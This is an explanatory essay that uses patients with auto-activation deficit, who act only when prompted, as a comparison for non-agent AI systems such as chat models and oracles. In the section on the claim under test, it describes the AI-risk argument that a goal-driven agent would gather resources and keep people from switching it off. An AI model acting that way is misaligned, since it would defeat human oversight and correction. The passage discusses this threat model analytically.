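# Patients who act only when prompted, as a comparison for AI systems that are not agents

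## What is being compared with what?

Auto-activation deficit is a neurological syndrome in which people almost stop acting or thinking of their own accord, but do both well when someone else prompts them. It usually follows damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep beneath the cortex, on both sides of the brain. The case report *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* lists other names for it, including athymhormia, psychic akinesia and loss of psychic self-activation. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) includes reversibility in the definition, meaning that outside stimulation can completely restore normal responses. Patients typically report that their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

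*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes one such patient, a 60-year-old university professor whom a neurologist followed for seven years. In all that time he never started the conversation. He would sit in the consulting room, motionless and silent, until the neurologist asked him a question, which he then answered briefly and to the point. When asked what had been going through his mind while he sat there, he always replied that nothing had.

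A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude shows a similar pattern from the outside. Between messages, the model is a very large file of numbers in a computer's memory, and no computation takes place. When a message arrives, a program uses those numbers to produce a reply piece by piece, then stops until the next message.

The patients and the AI systems share a pattern of behaviour: each has a capacity that lies idle until something outside sets it off. One can draw the comparison without supposing that a model has anything like basal ganglia, or an inner life that could be empty.

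### Wanting tea, getting up, making it

Suppose a woman at her desk wants a cup of tea. The goal content is what she is trying to bring about, which is tea and not coffee. Initiation is starting an action or a train of thought without a prompt, as she does when she gets up. Execution is carrying out the action, here filling the kettle, boiling the water and pouring. We usually call all of this "doing" because the parts run together, but a person can have one part without the next. She may want tea for an hour and stay in her chair, or get up at once and find that she cannot lift the kettle because she has a sprained wrist.

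Clinicians see the first of these failures in a severe form. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) defines initiation as the ability to start a task. It describes people with adynamia, a lack of drive after brain injury, who talk readily about their plans and know what they want to do but cannot get started. The professor seems to have lost the goal as well as the initiation. He had no appetite and said he ate only on principle, so it is doubtful that he would have wanted the tea. Yet people with his syndrome can usually make tea properly when asked.

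Initiation and execution are harder to separate than the example suggests, because making tea has several steps and each may need a fresh start. Palmisano and colleagues note that a verbal reminder can get a patient to begin a task, but he often needs further cues to finish it. He might fill the kettle, for example, and then just stand there. That could be a failure of execution or a second failure of initiation. A workable test is whether a prompt is enough to get him through the next step. If someone says "go on" and he then pours the water into the pot without spilling it, his ability to make tea was intact and he had only failed to start.

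Failing to plan an action is different from failing to start one. The review *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* distinguishes patients who have trouble working out a plan of action from patients who cannot start thoughts or actions by themselves but act relatively well when something external prompts them. For this comparison, planning belongs with execution, because someone who gets up to make tea and cannot work out whether the water or the tea leaves come first has already started and is having trouble carrying out the task. The review classes the inability to start as the most severe form of apathy.

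### Models, agents and oracles

In this comparison, a prompt is any outside stimulus that starts behaviour, such as a question or an order to a patient, or the input to a model. Rehabilitation specialists already speak of prompting patients, much as programmers speak of prompting models.

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections. It has learned from examples to continue text, and it computes only when it receives an input. We can infer little about its ability from the fact that it is otherwise idle. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, credit such models with human-level performance on diverse language tasks and impressive results on some tests of reasoning.

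An agent is a system that chooses actions, over many steps, because they serve a goal. Agency comes in degrees. A pocket calculator is not an agent, a satellite navigator that sends drivers round a traffic jam is a weak one, most animals are agents to some extent, and a person running a business is one to a high degree.

A self-directed agent also sets or keeps goals that nobody has just given it. A courier who takes each parcel where the office tells him is an agent, and he is a self-directed one if he decides to start his own courier firm. A system that receives a goal on Monday and is still pursuing it on Thursday without further prompting also counts as self-directed, even though the goal came from somebody else.

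An oracle is a proposed AI system that only answers questions. A chat model that people use only for questions comes close to one in practice, but an oracle's builders would restrict it to answering by design. A developer can put an ordinary language model in an agent loop, a program that feeds the model's output and the results of that output back as the next input, so that it carries on without a person. The patients can therefore be compared with both existing prompted models and proposed oracles. A model in an agent loop is a different case because the program, rather than a person, prompts it.

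### The claim under test

The claim is that any sufficiently capable AI system must become a self-directed agent. Much of the worry about advanced AI depends on something like this claim. An agent with large goals of its own has reasons to gather money, computers and influence, and to keep people from switching it off, because these things help with almost any large goal. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. These reasons don't obviously apply to a system that answers a question and stops. If the claim is true, nobody can build a very capable system of this second kind and expect it to stay that way, so any safety plan that relies on one fails. If the claim is false, such a system is at least possible, though companies may still build agents because agents are more useful. The claim has weaker and stronger versions, and the argument from the patients is more relevant to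 some than to others.

### What a single case can show

That argument is an inference from a dissociation, a case in which a person has lost one ability and kept another. Neurologists have long reasoned this way. If ability A requires ability B, then everyone who exercises A has B. One person who exercises A without B is therefore enough to make the claim false, even if that person is old, ill and unlike anyone else.

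The study by Kean and colleagues is a good model because its question was so similar in form. Many philosophers and linguists have held that people reason in language and that abstract logic is impossible without it. The researchers tested two people, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, whose brain damage had destroyed much of the left-hemisphere tissue that supports language. Both scored at or below chance on tests of understanding sentences. They then played two games that needed no words. In one, they saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5 7 into 7 5 7, and had to guess the rule and try it on new lists. The other was a test of geometric patterns with one piece missing, on which S.A. got 25 of 30 items right and G.S. got 26. *Separating logic and language*, Michalowski's MIT News account of the work, reports that the two solved the problems as well as a control group did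 and could convey the rules they had found by gesture or with a sketch. So a person who cannot follow a sentence can still find an abstract rule and apply it.

That result concerns what reasoning needs, but a patient cannot show what healthy people ordinarily use when they reason. Kean and colleagues scanned the brains of healthy adults and found that the language areas responded little or not at all to the demands of logic tasks. But *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, an earlier study, found that healthy people's language areas were active during a task about the meaning of events, although the task could be done without them. Healthy people may well start many trains of thought of their own while answering a hard question. The professor's answers would still show that some good answers can be reached without doing so.

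A dissociation in an adult also does not show how the surviving ability developed. Kean and colleagues write that their findings do not address the part language may play when children acquire logical concepts or learn to reason. The evidence on that is unsettled. Some researchers report that infants who cannot yet talk already reason by elimination, while others have seen children as old as two and a half fail simple problems of this sort. The review *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities* likewise treats losing a skill as fundamentally different from having trouble acquiring it. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* argues, in the case of language, that two abilities may become separate during development, so their separateness in adults does not show that they started out separate.

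This limit matters especially in the professor's case. Before his illness he was a hyperactive man who started work at three in the morning, and he had learned whatever he knew during those years, before the neurologist questioned him. His answers show that a mind can keep answering questions after it has lost the ability to initiate action, but not whether a mind that had never initiated anything could have come to know as much.

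A dissociation also doesn't show how common such cases are. The group study *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia or language delay* reports a search of large datasets for exceptional people who had lost most of their comprehension of language and still reasoned well. One of the tests was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out by trial and error the rule for sorting a pack of cards. Seventy per cent of the patients completed between two and six of the six categories, and none of those patients had severe language impairment. On a second test, which asks people to arrange pictures in order, nine of the ten best performers had no aphasia. These results are consistent with the cases of S.A. and G.S., because the group figures show what usually happens, whereas the claim that reasoning "requires" language is about what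 is possible. The group figures alone would lead a reader to conclude that reasoning needs language, and the two cases alone might suggest that language makes no difference to it. Similarly, one patient who answers well without any initiative could refute the claim that good answers must come with initiative, but would not show how likely an AI system is to be like him.

Neuropsychologists often ask for more than a single case of this kind. They look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms the first ability and spares the second while another lesion does the reverse, and they take it as a sign that two brain areas work in relative independence. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* traces the classical reading of such findings to the much-criticized assumption that the mind consists of modules, separate subsystems that each have their own job. The argument from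 the patients doesn't need this assumption. Even if starting is simply harder than answering, so that any damage impairs starting first, there would still be people who answer without starting.

The argument needs a case that is clean in two respects, and the first is that the lost ability must be completely lost. In the group study, people who had lost grammar but kept much of their comprehension often did well, so the researchers concluded only that *grammar* and reasoning are independent, not language and reasoning. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia who still understood many single words. One of them, who also goes by the initials S.A., could write the correct name for 24 of 60 pictures. A defender of the old view can always attribute such patients' performance to the language they still have. In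 the professor's case, the remaining ability would be a small amount of initiative that nobody in the room noticed.

For the comparison to work, the surviving ability has to be intact. The professor's memory was intact and his general intellect was high, but on the same card-sorting test he had not found the first rule after 50 trials. Such deficits often accompany the syndrome, but not always. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported three patients whose intellectual capacities were normal and whose inertia lifted when somebody stimulated them. The comparison has to rely mainly on cases like these.

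## What do the patients do when prompted, and when left alone?

*Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981) describes a man who was young and healthy when a reaction to a wasp sting damaged his brain in 1968. He still had mild jerky movements, but the mental changes disabled him far more. He performed compulsive acts to an unusual degree, without the anxiety or doubt that normally go with them. He also had what his neurologists called a "mental vacuum", although his intellect and feelings were close to normal. They suggested that he had lost an auto-activation system, which normally starts mental activity by itself, and the name auto-activation deficit comes from their phrase.

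Laplane and Dubois later wrote about an active businessman whom a wasp had stung, very probably the same person. Bernard Baars quotes their account in *Empty mind* (2002). The man did almost nothing all day and took no visible interest in anybody. In time he began to buy a newspaper, read it quickly and watch television, but he was still idle for most of the day. Yet he could play high-level bridge when somebody stimulated him. His condition surprised him but didn't bore him.

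A good bridge player remembers which cards have been played, works out from the bidding what the others hold, and plans the play of thirteen cards. But a player rarely has to wait long before someone else's bid or card calls for a response. The businessman could therefore think hard without having to start thinking unprompted.

Another of Laplane and Dubois's patients had a cigarette between his lips but did not light it, and he stayed like that in bed for thirty minutes. He told somebody who asked that he was waiting for a light. A third stood with his hands on a lawn mower for 45 minutes, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to move and the block disappeared at once. Both men had stalled partway through what they were doing.

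Ali-Chérif and colleagues in Marseille saw the same stalling in patients with carbon monoxide poisoning. Michel Habib, the professor's neurologist, quotes them in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*. They wrote that an action tended to stop unless something outside the patient kept it up, but that if the stimulus was strong enough to produce an action at all, the patient always carried it out correctly.

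The youngest patient was a woman of 19. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the central square of their village in Corsica for a short rest before going home. They found her in the same place after sunset. On another occasion she lay down on a beach in the shade of an umbrella. The shade moved with the sun, but she stayed where she was for hours, and her parents found her badly sunburnt.

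The sunburn suggests that discomfort, which would get most people to move, had little effect on her. Hunger had little effect on another of Habib's patients, a 64-year-old retired police officer who never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. Isabelle Arnulf, a sleep researcher who has studied people with the syndrome, told Live Science that someone has to tell them to eat, drink or go to the toilet. In nearly all these cases, the prompt that works comes from another person. There are several theories about why a son's voice can get a patient to act when hunger doesn't.

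### How complete is the contrast?

The cases make it tempting to say that these patients do nothing alone and everything when asked. Neither half is quite right.

Some patients do a fair amount when left alone, but their behaviour is peculiar. Two of the three patients whom Laplane and colleagues described in 1984 had stereotyped behaviours that looked like compulsions. One of Laplane's early patients felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Nobody had asked him to count, so it is hard to call the counting anything but unprompted, even if it served no purpose he could have named. Laplane's group at first gave the compulsions a lot of attention, but Habib says they later proved inessential to the diagnosis, and he mentions none in the professor or the police officer.

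The professor also kept up some useful activity. He still did part of his teaching, as a routine, and went to board meetings, though he never spoke there on his own initiative. He told Habib that he had to force himself to get up in the morning and did things only because he ought to. His case is best known for his silences in the consulting room, but because he could force himself out of bed, he is a poor example of someone who can no longer start anything himself. The young woman in the square is a better example, at least on the days her parents described.

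Prompts don't always work as fully as Laplane and Dubois's definition requires. In *Can we still dream when the mind is blank* (2013), Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, including Dubois, call the loss of self-driven behaviour partially reversible. Habib notes that in some cases even outside stimulation fails to produce appropriate behaviour. How long the effect lasts also varies. Habib cites another team's case of a 58-year-old former travelling salesman who stayed in bed each morning until somebody encouraged him to get up and dress. He then went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day.

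A patient like the salesman takes one action per prompt. The businessman at the card table kept up a complicated performance when given steady small prompts. The patients in the dream study fell somewhere in between. According to Medical Xpress (2013), they could sit idle and mute for hours, but when prompted they could often do mathematics, sing a song or recall memories.

### An empty mind

Patients often report having no thoughts when left alone between prompts, a state doctors call mental emptiness. Most people in the same situation will plan supper, replay an argument or worry about money.

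The syndrome is easy to mistake for depression, since a depressed person may also sit for hours and lose interest in work, food and family. Habib argues that depression always brings an inner experience of sadness and negative thoughts, and his patients had neither. The police officer reported no sadness or anxiety, and the professor never seemed bored in seven years. According to Baars, patients react appropriately to good or bad news but soon return to a neutral state. *Disrupted auto-activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) reports that a woman of 78 with the syndrome showed no evidence of depression on a standard questionnaire.

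The distinction between an empty mind and depression holds up fairly well even when the damage is in a similar place. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros et al.) mentions a patient with damage on both sides of the ventral pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia, after a methadone overdose. The patient's thinking was intact, but they had low mood, hopelessness, poor self-esteem and guilt, which a person with an empty mind would not report.

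The evidence is limited because the patients describe their empty minds only when somebody asks. A man might have had a few idle thoughts and forgotten them, or might say "nothing" because it is the easiest answer. The question is also a prompt, so nobody can observe the unprompted mind by asking about it. The professor's replies were consistent over seven years, and patients in different hospitals describe the same thing, which makes the reports more credible, though they could still be wrong.

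The study by Leu-Semenescu and colleagues offers a way round part of this problem. In REM sleep, the stage in which people have most of their vivid dreams, the brainstem sends signals up to the cortex. The researchers reasoned that these signals might set the patients' minds going at night, as another person does by day. They monitored 13 patients and 13 healthy people over two nights, woke them from REM sleep and from other stages, and asked what had been in their minds. They also had participants keep dream diaries at home. Live Science reports that the patients' diaries came back blank day after day, as one would expect from people who don't start things unprompted.

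Four of the 13 patients (31 per cent) reported some mental content when the researchers woke them from REM sleep, compared with 92 per cent of the healthy group. The patients' dreams were short and plain, such as shaving or talking to family, without bizarre or emotional content. Leu-Semenescu and colleagues conclude that the brainstem can produce simple dream images on its own, but that a full dream with a plot and feelings needs the higher parts of the cortex to interpret those images. The patients slept about as long and as soundly as the healthy group, so poor sleep probably doesn't explain the missing dreams, although six patients lacked sleep spindles, which are short bursts of brain waves in non-REM sleep.

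The study also gives the best available count of how common mental emptiness is. Of the 13 patients, six had completely blank minds by day, one had a partial blank, and the other six had the inertia without the emptiness. The two symptoms usually appear together in the famous cases, but a person can evidently sit still all day and still have thoughts. Live Science wrongly describes all 13 patients as having completely blank minds.

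Two patients had blank minds by day but still reported dreams, which bears on whether thought can start without a prompt. If their reports are accurate, mental content arose while nobody was speaking to them, although the brainstem may have supplied a stimulus. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only two people and the researchers had to wake them and ask. The other nine patients said nothing even when woken and questioned directly. That counts somewhat against the idea that the patients have a normal flow of thoughts and don't volunteer them, unless they forget dreams faster than other people do.

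### Where the damage lies

The syndrome is the most severe form of apathy, worse than the loss of interest that follows many strokes but milder than akinetic mutism, in which a person is awake but scarcely moves or speaks even when spoken to. The boundaries are disputed. Some neurologists have treated the inertia as a mild form of akinetic mutism, while Laplane and Dubois distinguished their syndrome from abulia, a general weakness of will. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* describes a stroke that caused akinetic mutism by damaging the same structure as in several of the cases above, so the site of the damage alone does not determine which condition a patient will have.

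That structure is the globus pallidus, or pallidum. Brain scans of the 1984 patients showed damage mainly there, on both sides, after toxic illness. The professor and the police officer had small strokes in a neighbouring structure, the caudate nucleus, again on both sides. The salesman's two small strokes were in the medial thalamus, near the centre of the brain, which passes signals from the basal ganglia to the cortex. All three belong to one circuit, which runs from the frontal cortex through the caudate region, the pallidum and the thalamus, and back. Habib argues that a break anywhere in the circuit can produce the syndrome, provided it happens on both sides.

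Some of Habib's evidence comes from patients with damage in a different part of the circuit on each side of the brain. One had a stroke in the right caudate and, several years later, another in the white matter of the left frontal lobe. The inertia appeared only after the second stroke. Other teams have reported the syndrome in people with caudate damage on one side and pallidal damage on the other. These cases fit the idea that each half of the brain has a copy of the circuit and that one copy can stand in for the other. A few reports describe inertia after damage on one side only, but Habib suspects that it is temporary in those cases.

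Many people with damage in these places don't develop the syndrome and still start things for themselves. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a review of published cases, found abulia in 28 per cent of people with caudate damage and in 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei, which include the pallidum. Habib cites a smaller series in which 15 of 25 patients with caudate strokes had abulia. The two caudate figures may not conflict, because doctors who count every loss of spontaneity will find more cases than those who count only severe ones.

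### Is intelligence intact?

Many accounts say that these patients' intelligence is intact, and this seems true of some of them, including the three patients of 1984. The professor's mind was nearly as well preserved, except that he failed at card sorting, as did at least one other patient.

In that test the examiner says only "right" or "wrong" after each card. The patient has to guess the rule, such as sorting by colour, and then notice when it changes. De Witte and colleagues' patient, the 78-year-old woman, did no better than the professor and found no rule in 64 cards. In the same period she scored 31 out of 36, at the 95th percentile, on a version of Raven's matrices, the test of geometric patterns with a piece missing. Her scores for reading, writing, arithmetic and understanding speech were at or near the maximum.

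These two tests differ in how much the patient has to supply. In Raven's matrices, the pattern and the possible answers are on the page. In card sorting, the examiner prompts the patient with every card, but the patient has to come up with a hypothesis himself and give it up when it fails. Perhaps the patients answer well when the question contains most of what they need, and do badly when they have to add something of their own.

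The fullest test results for any single patient come from LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide with eight years of schooling, whom Riveros and colleagues followed for three years. A heroin overdose stopped his circulation and left him in a coma for 15 days. He woke with no drive, did not talk or begin anything unless someone stimulated him, and said when questioned that his mind was completely empty. At four months he had so little initiative that he could complete only part of the testing, so an examiner's questions are not always enough. The researchers tested him again at 15 and 36 months.

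| What LD did | 15 months | 36 months | Normal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 99 | 92 | 100 ± 15 |
| Verbal part of an intelligence test | 79 | 84 | 100 ± 15 |
| Words recalled without help | 15 | 13 | 39 ± 5 |
| Words recalled in total, with and without hints | 40 | 40 | 46 ± 2 |
| Naming things in a category | 8 | 15 | 23 ± 5 |
| Naming words that start with a given letter | 3 | 9 | 16 ± 5 |
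| Correct ways of sorting cards, found unaided | 8 | 12 | 15 ± 2 |
| Rules for sorting cards, correctly named | 2 | 3 | 14 ± 2 |
| Sorting cards after explicit hints | 24 | 24 | 23 ± 1 |

LD's matrices score stays close to average. His fluency scores, which measure how many words he could produce in a category or with a given first letter, are far below normal. He named 8 things in a category where a healthy person might name 23.

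Without hints, he recalled about a third as many words as a healthy person, but with them he came much closer to normal. He sorted the cards poorly on his own and perfectly well once the examiner gave explicit hints. This looks like the whole syndrome on a small scale, with the hints playing the same role as the son at the lawn mower.

That reading explains only some of the results. In one part of the sorting test, LD was asked to name the rules for sorting the cards, and he named 2 and then 3, where healthy people name 14. He couldn't do this even when asked directly, so failing to start is not a good description of his difficulty.

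LD's partial recovery over the next two years is even stronger evidence against a single deficit. By 36 months he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He reported more feeling, more mental activity and some dreams, like the patients in the sleep laboratory who still dreamed. His emotional indifference and loss of drive had improved by about 75 per cent on a rating scale. Several drugs, including the Parkinson's drug levodopa, had made no difference to his drive during the first 15 months, so they are unlikely to explain the recovery. But his unaided recall was no better, he still could not plan complicated activities without direction, and a measure of how well he carried through practical tasks improved by only 15 per cent. If his trouble with memory and planning had been the same inertia on a small scale, it should have improved along with his drive.

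Fluency is a partial exception. LD's category score nearly doubled and his letter score tripled, though both were still low and the researchers call the change slight. Of the tests in the battery, fluency perhaps depends most on keeping oneself going, because the patient must list words for a minute after a single instruction. It might therefore be expected to change with his drive.

The salesman with the thalamic strokes recovered his thinking but not his drive. In Habib's account, he began with poor memory and poor abstract reasoning, and these problems gradually disappeared over the first 12 months while his inertia stayed exactly the same. Since the other man recovered his drive but not his thinking, the two cases come close to a double dissociation.

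The salesman's recovery appears to have been less complete than Habib's summary implies. Engelborghs et al. (2000), in *Loss of psychic self-activation after paramedian bithalamic infarction*, describe a man who developed the syndrome after the same heart procedure, with strokes in the same place, and who appears to be the same patient. They agree that his apathy stayed unchanged. But they write that the accompanying symptoms faded except for a decline in memory, so his reasoning may well have returned.

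Riveros and colleagues cite two other patients in whom loss of self-activation and poor planning occurred separately, as lasting differences and not through recovery. One had damage to the lower part of the pallidum on both sides and lost self-activation, but had no trouble with planning or flexible thinking. The other had damage to the upper part and had trouble with planning but no loss of self-activation. LD's scans fit this pattern, since his damage was heaviest in the upper regions and spared most of the lower ones. The researchers think his drive came back because the lower regions were damaged but not destroyed. If they are right, poor planning often accompanies inertia because the two circuits lie close together and a stroke or a lack of oxygen tends to damage both.

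A patient's answer to a prompt may be fluent and confident but false. De Witte and colleagues asked the 78-year-old woman, who lived in a nursing home, to describe a typical morning. She said that she got up at six to make breakfast for her two children, who had left home long before. She also said that her husband, who had died 18 years earlier, was at home with her daughter. She sometimes made such claims unprompted, so her mind was hardly blank, even though she took no initiative to talk to anyone. Her normal scores for language and matrices would be a misleading guide to how reliable her statements were. None of the other patients described here invented things like this, and De Witte and colleagues call the combination exceptional.

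### A small and mixed group

The evidence comes from rather few people. The classic reports cover one, two or three patients each, and the 13 in the dream study are a large group for this field. Some patients probably appear in more than one paper, since Dubois was an author of the 1984 report, the 2001 review and the dream study. The patients are aged 19 to 78, and the causes include a wasp sting, carbon monoxide, a heroin overdose, a heart procedure and small strokes. Poisoning and lack of oxygen rarely damage only one part of the brain. LD had swelling across the whole brain at first and later some shrinkage of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, so his poor recall may have little to do with the basal ganglia.

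The terminology is also confusing. Laplane and colleagues use "psychic akinesia" for patients who respond when somebody stimulates them. In the series of caudate strokes that Habib cites, doctors used the same term for three patients who had lost their responses to outside stimuli. Pooling cases by name therefore mixes people who respond to a prompt with people who don't.

Doctors are also more likely to write up a man who can play bridge but cannot start mowing a lawn than one who is generally slow and forgetful. Riveros and colleagues point out that earlier reports of single patients often lacked systematic testing, and they count very few people who clearly lost motivation but kept their ability to think. LD took much the same set of tests twice, 21 months apart, but for most of the others, the claim that intelligence survived depends on a short examination, a few scores or a neurologist's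 impression of the patient's answers.

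## What does a prompt supply that the patient lacks?

Suppose a nurse puts a bowl in front of a patient and says, "Peel these four potatoes, please." She has given him a signal to start now, a topic (the potatoes, not the washing-up), a goal (peeled potatoes), and a standard for being finished (all four are peeled). If she stays and says "go on" when he slows down, she also gives him a renewed push.

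Healthy people supply all of these for themselves most of the time. The patients clearly lack some of them, and it matters which. A patient who needs only a signal to start still has his own plans and wishes. One who also needs to be given the goal has lost much more, and his good performance when prompted owes more to the person prompting him.

The case of the man at the lawn mower comes closest to a prompt that supplies only a start signal. His hands were already on the machine, so he presumably knew what he was there to do, and his son's order told him little except when to start. But a spoken order is hard to reduce to a start signal, because the patient may also care about the person giving it. This man may have cared more about pleasing his son than about the grass.

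The retired police officer lacked more than a signal to start. According to *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, he made no plans and showed no sign of needs or desires. He ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. Saying "now" to such a man would achieve little because he is not waiting to do anything, so somebody has to tell him what to do.

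The travelling salesman with the thalamic strokes also seems to have needed prompting throughout a task, not just at the start. His doctors, whom Habib quotes, wrote that any activity they had induced stopped immediately when the outside stimulation disappeared. Yet he finished dressing each morning before he went back to bed, perhaps because the staff stayed with him until he was done.

There is less evidence about the standard for when a task is finished, because these patients usually stop early or never begin, rather than carry on too long. The man who had to count until he reached a multiple of nine had his own stopping rule, but it wasn't useful. There is, however, a good experiment on the related question of how much effort a task deserves.

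### Squeezing for money

The experiment in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) compared thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit to thirteen people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. The patients with auto-activation deficit all had damage on both sides of the brain to the pallidum and the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that includes the caudate. Parkinson's disease deprives the striatum of dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, and it often brings apathy too.

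The researchers suspected that the patients had lost incentive motivation, the process that turns an expected reward into effort. To test this, they had everyone squeeze a hand grip in two tasks. In the instructed task, the experimenters asked for different levels of force. In the incentive task, people could win different amounts of money, depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which is how easily the skin carries a small electric current. It rises slightly when people sweat, so it gives a rough measure of emotional arousal.

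The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, and their skin responded to the sums of money in the same way. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not squeeze differently for different sums. The researchers concluded that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of possible rewards.

The size of the prize did not affect how hard the patients squeezed. Weakness does not explain this, because they squeezed harder when told to. Nor does a failure to notice the money, because their skin responded to it.

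In both tasks somebody had asked the patient to squeeze a grip, so he knew what to do and had a reason to start. In the instructed task he was also told how hard to squeeze. In the incentive task he had a reason to squeeze hard but had to decide for himself how hard, and he failed that task. If the result carries over to daily life, offering such a man ten pounds to mow the lawn should work less well than telling him to mow it.

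Healthy people seem to adjust their effort without thinking about it. *How the brain translates money into force* reports an experiment in which they squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not say how much was at stake. This makes the patients' failure more puzzling in one way, because a clever person who has lost this automatic response could still reason that a larger prize is worth a harder squeeze, and then squeeze harder. Either the patients did not reason this way or the reasoning did not affect their grip.

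The experiment had no healthy group, so it shows that the patients resembled people with Parkinson's disease in two respects, not that they were normal. With thirteen people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a modest difference in skin conductance or in the response to instructions.

A larger problem is that the experiment measured how hard people squeezed, and the patients' main trouble is getting started. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation* reports that activity in a dopamine pathway from the midbrain to the cortex correlated with how hard people squeezed for a reward, but not with how quickly they began. So a patient might have one fault that affects starting and another that affects force, even if they look like a single fault.

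Other conditions also weaken the effect of money on effort. In *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, emotional arousal helped people with major depression squeeze harder, but the prospect of a reward did not. They felt they had made more effort for the larger sums, although they had not. Koob, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *To engage or not engage* that damage to the connections between cortex and striatum may weaken the response to incentives after a stroke. Insensitivity to rewards may well be part of the syndrome, but it can't by itself explain the empty mind, because depressed people can be insensitive to rewards without having an empty mind.

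### How much of the answer is in the question

A prompt can also help by narrowing what there is to do. "Tell me something" and "What is the capital of France?" both signal the listener to start, but the second leaves the listener much less to supply.

LD, the young kitchen aide, sorted cards poorly by himself and well with explicit hints. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* also reports an intermediate condition in which the examiner gave only abstract hints. With these he managed 17 sorts at 15 months, about twice as many as he had found alone, and 22 at 36 months, against a normal 20. So he improved as the prompt contained more of the answer.

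His memory worked in much the same way. Hints brought back most of the words he could not recall alone, and he was almost perfect at recognising the words. He had evidently stored them but could not retrieve them without help. The hint could be called a start signal for each word, but it also guides his search, and the test can't separate these two effects.

A prompt can both signal a patient to start and narrow the choice of what to do. Dynamic aphasia, a speech disorder that usually follows damage to the left frontal lobe, helps separate these effects. People with this disorder can typically understand speech, name objects and repeat sentences, but they say very little unprompted. They can complete a sentence that has only one sensible ending, such as "She unlocked the front door with her". If the sentence could end in dozens of ways, such as "On Saturday he bought a", some of them cannot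 complete it, although they know plenty of suitable words. Both beginnings are equally clear signals to start speaking. One explanation is that the possible words compete and none is selected.

Having few options may help to explain why the businessman could play bridge so well. The game prompted him steadily, and he never had more than thirteen cards to choose from, often fewer because he had to follow suit if he could. On an empty afternoon he had far more options and nothing to prompt him to choose one. Nobody appears to have tested whether patients with auto-activation deficit do worse as the number of possible answers grows, though the experiment would be fairly easy.

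### Three accounts of what has gone wrong

Neurologists have proposed several mechanisms for the syndrome, and these imply different things about why a prompt works.

Laplane suggested that the basal ganglia normally help to keep the frontal cortex active. On his account, when damage on both sides of the brain removes this support, the frontal cortex becomes less active and people stop acting and thinking spontaneously. Brain scans of patients with pallidal damage supported this explanation by showing moderately reduced blood flow in the frontal cortex.

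On this view, a prompt rouses an underactive cortex from outside. If so, its content should not matter much as long as the prompt is strong enough, and a loud noise might work nearly as well as a request. Planning and other abilities that depend on the frontal cortex should also fail and recover along with the patient's drive.

The evidence on whether reduced frontal activity explains the inertia is mixed. Habib reports that the police officer's scan showed reduced blood flow in the basal ganglia but no significant change in the frontal cortex. The salesman's thinking recovered over twelve months while his drive did not, so Habib argues that a general loss of frontal activity cannot explain the inertia. But the salesman's scans kept showing low blood flow in the middle part of the frontal cortex throughout that year. A supporter of Laplane's view could reply that this part matters for initiative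 and the rest for reasoning. LD also had reduced blood flow at the front of the brain on both sides.

Habib's explanation starts with emotion. Suppose a hungry man sees a plate of food. The amygdala, which links things with their emotional value, registers that the food is worth having. The part of the basal ganglia that deals with emotion then converts this value into a push towards action, which drives two neighbouring circuits, one for movement and one for thought. Habib compares the three circuits to gears that turn together, with dopamine as their fuel. If damage stops the emotional gear, the other two may be intact and still not turn.

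A prompt would then start movement and thought from outside, without any help from feeling. This explains why a single kind of damage stops both action and thought, and why a request can bring both back. It also fits the later grip experiment, in which the patients' bodies responded to the value of the money, but this response did not lead to effort. An instruction could lead to effort directly, without depending on that response.

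Habib's model also implies that prompting should restore action and thought but not emotional expression, because the part that produces it is damaged. LD's case supports this. When his doctors asked about his feelings, he said that he had none, but that he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. They could not provoke any sign of such a reaction. However, Baars describes brief reactions to good or bad news, which suggest that strong news may work as a prompt for a while. If so, the loss of expression is not as fixed as Habib supposed.

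Levy and Dubois give the third account in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*. At any moment, many possible actions and thoughts are weakly active in the brain. In their view, the basal ganglia amplify the relevant signal so that the frontal cortex can pick it out. Damage to the output of the basal ganglia removes this amplification. The signal to get up and make lunch may still be there, but it no longer stands out from the rest.

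On this account, a prompt helps by providing a signal that is already strong. A clear and specific order should work better than a vague one, and a weak prompt may fail. According to Levy and Dubois, the frontal cortex needs the amplified signal to maintain and change a course of action as well as to begin one, so activity should also lapse when the prompting stops. This matches the salesman, who stopped when people stopped encouraging him. The account might also explain why LD did so much better with explicit hints, although his poor planning seems to have come partly from separate damage.

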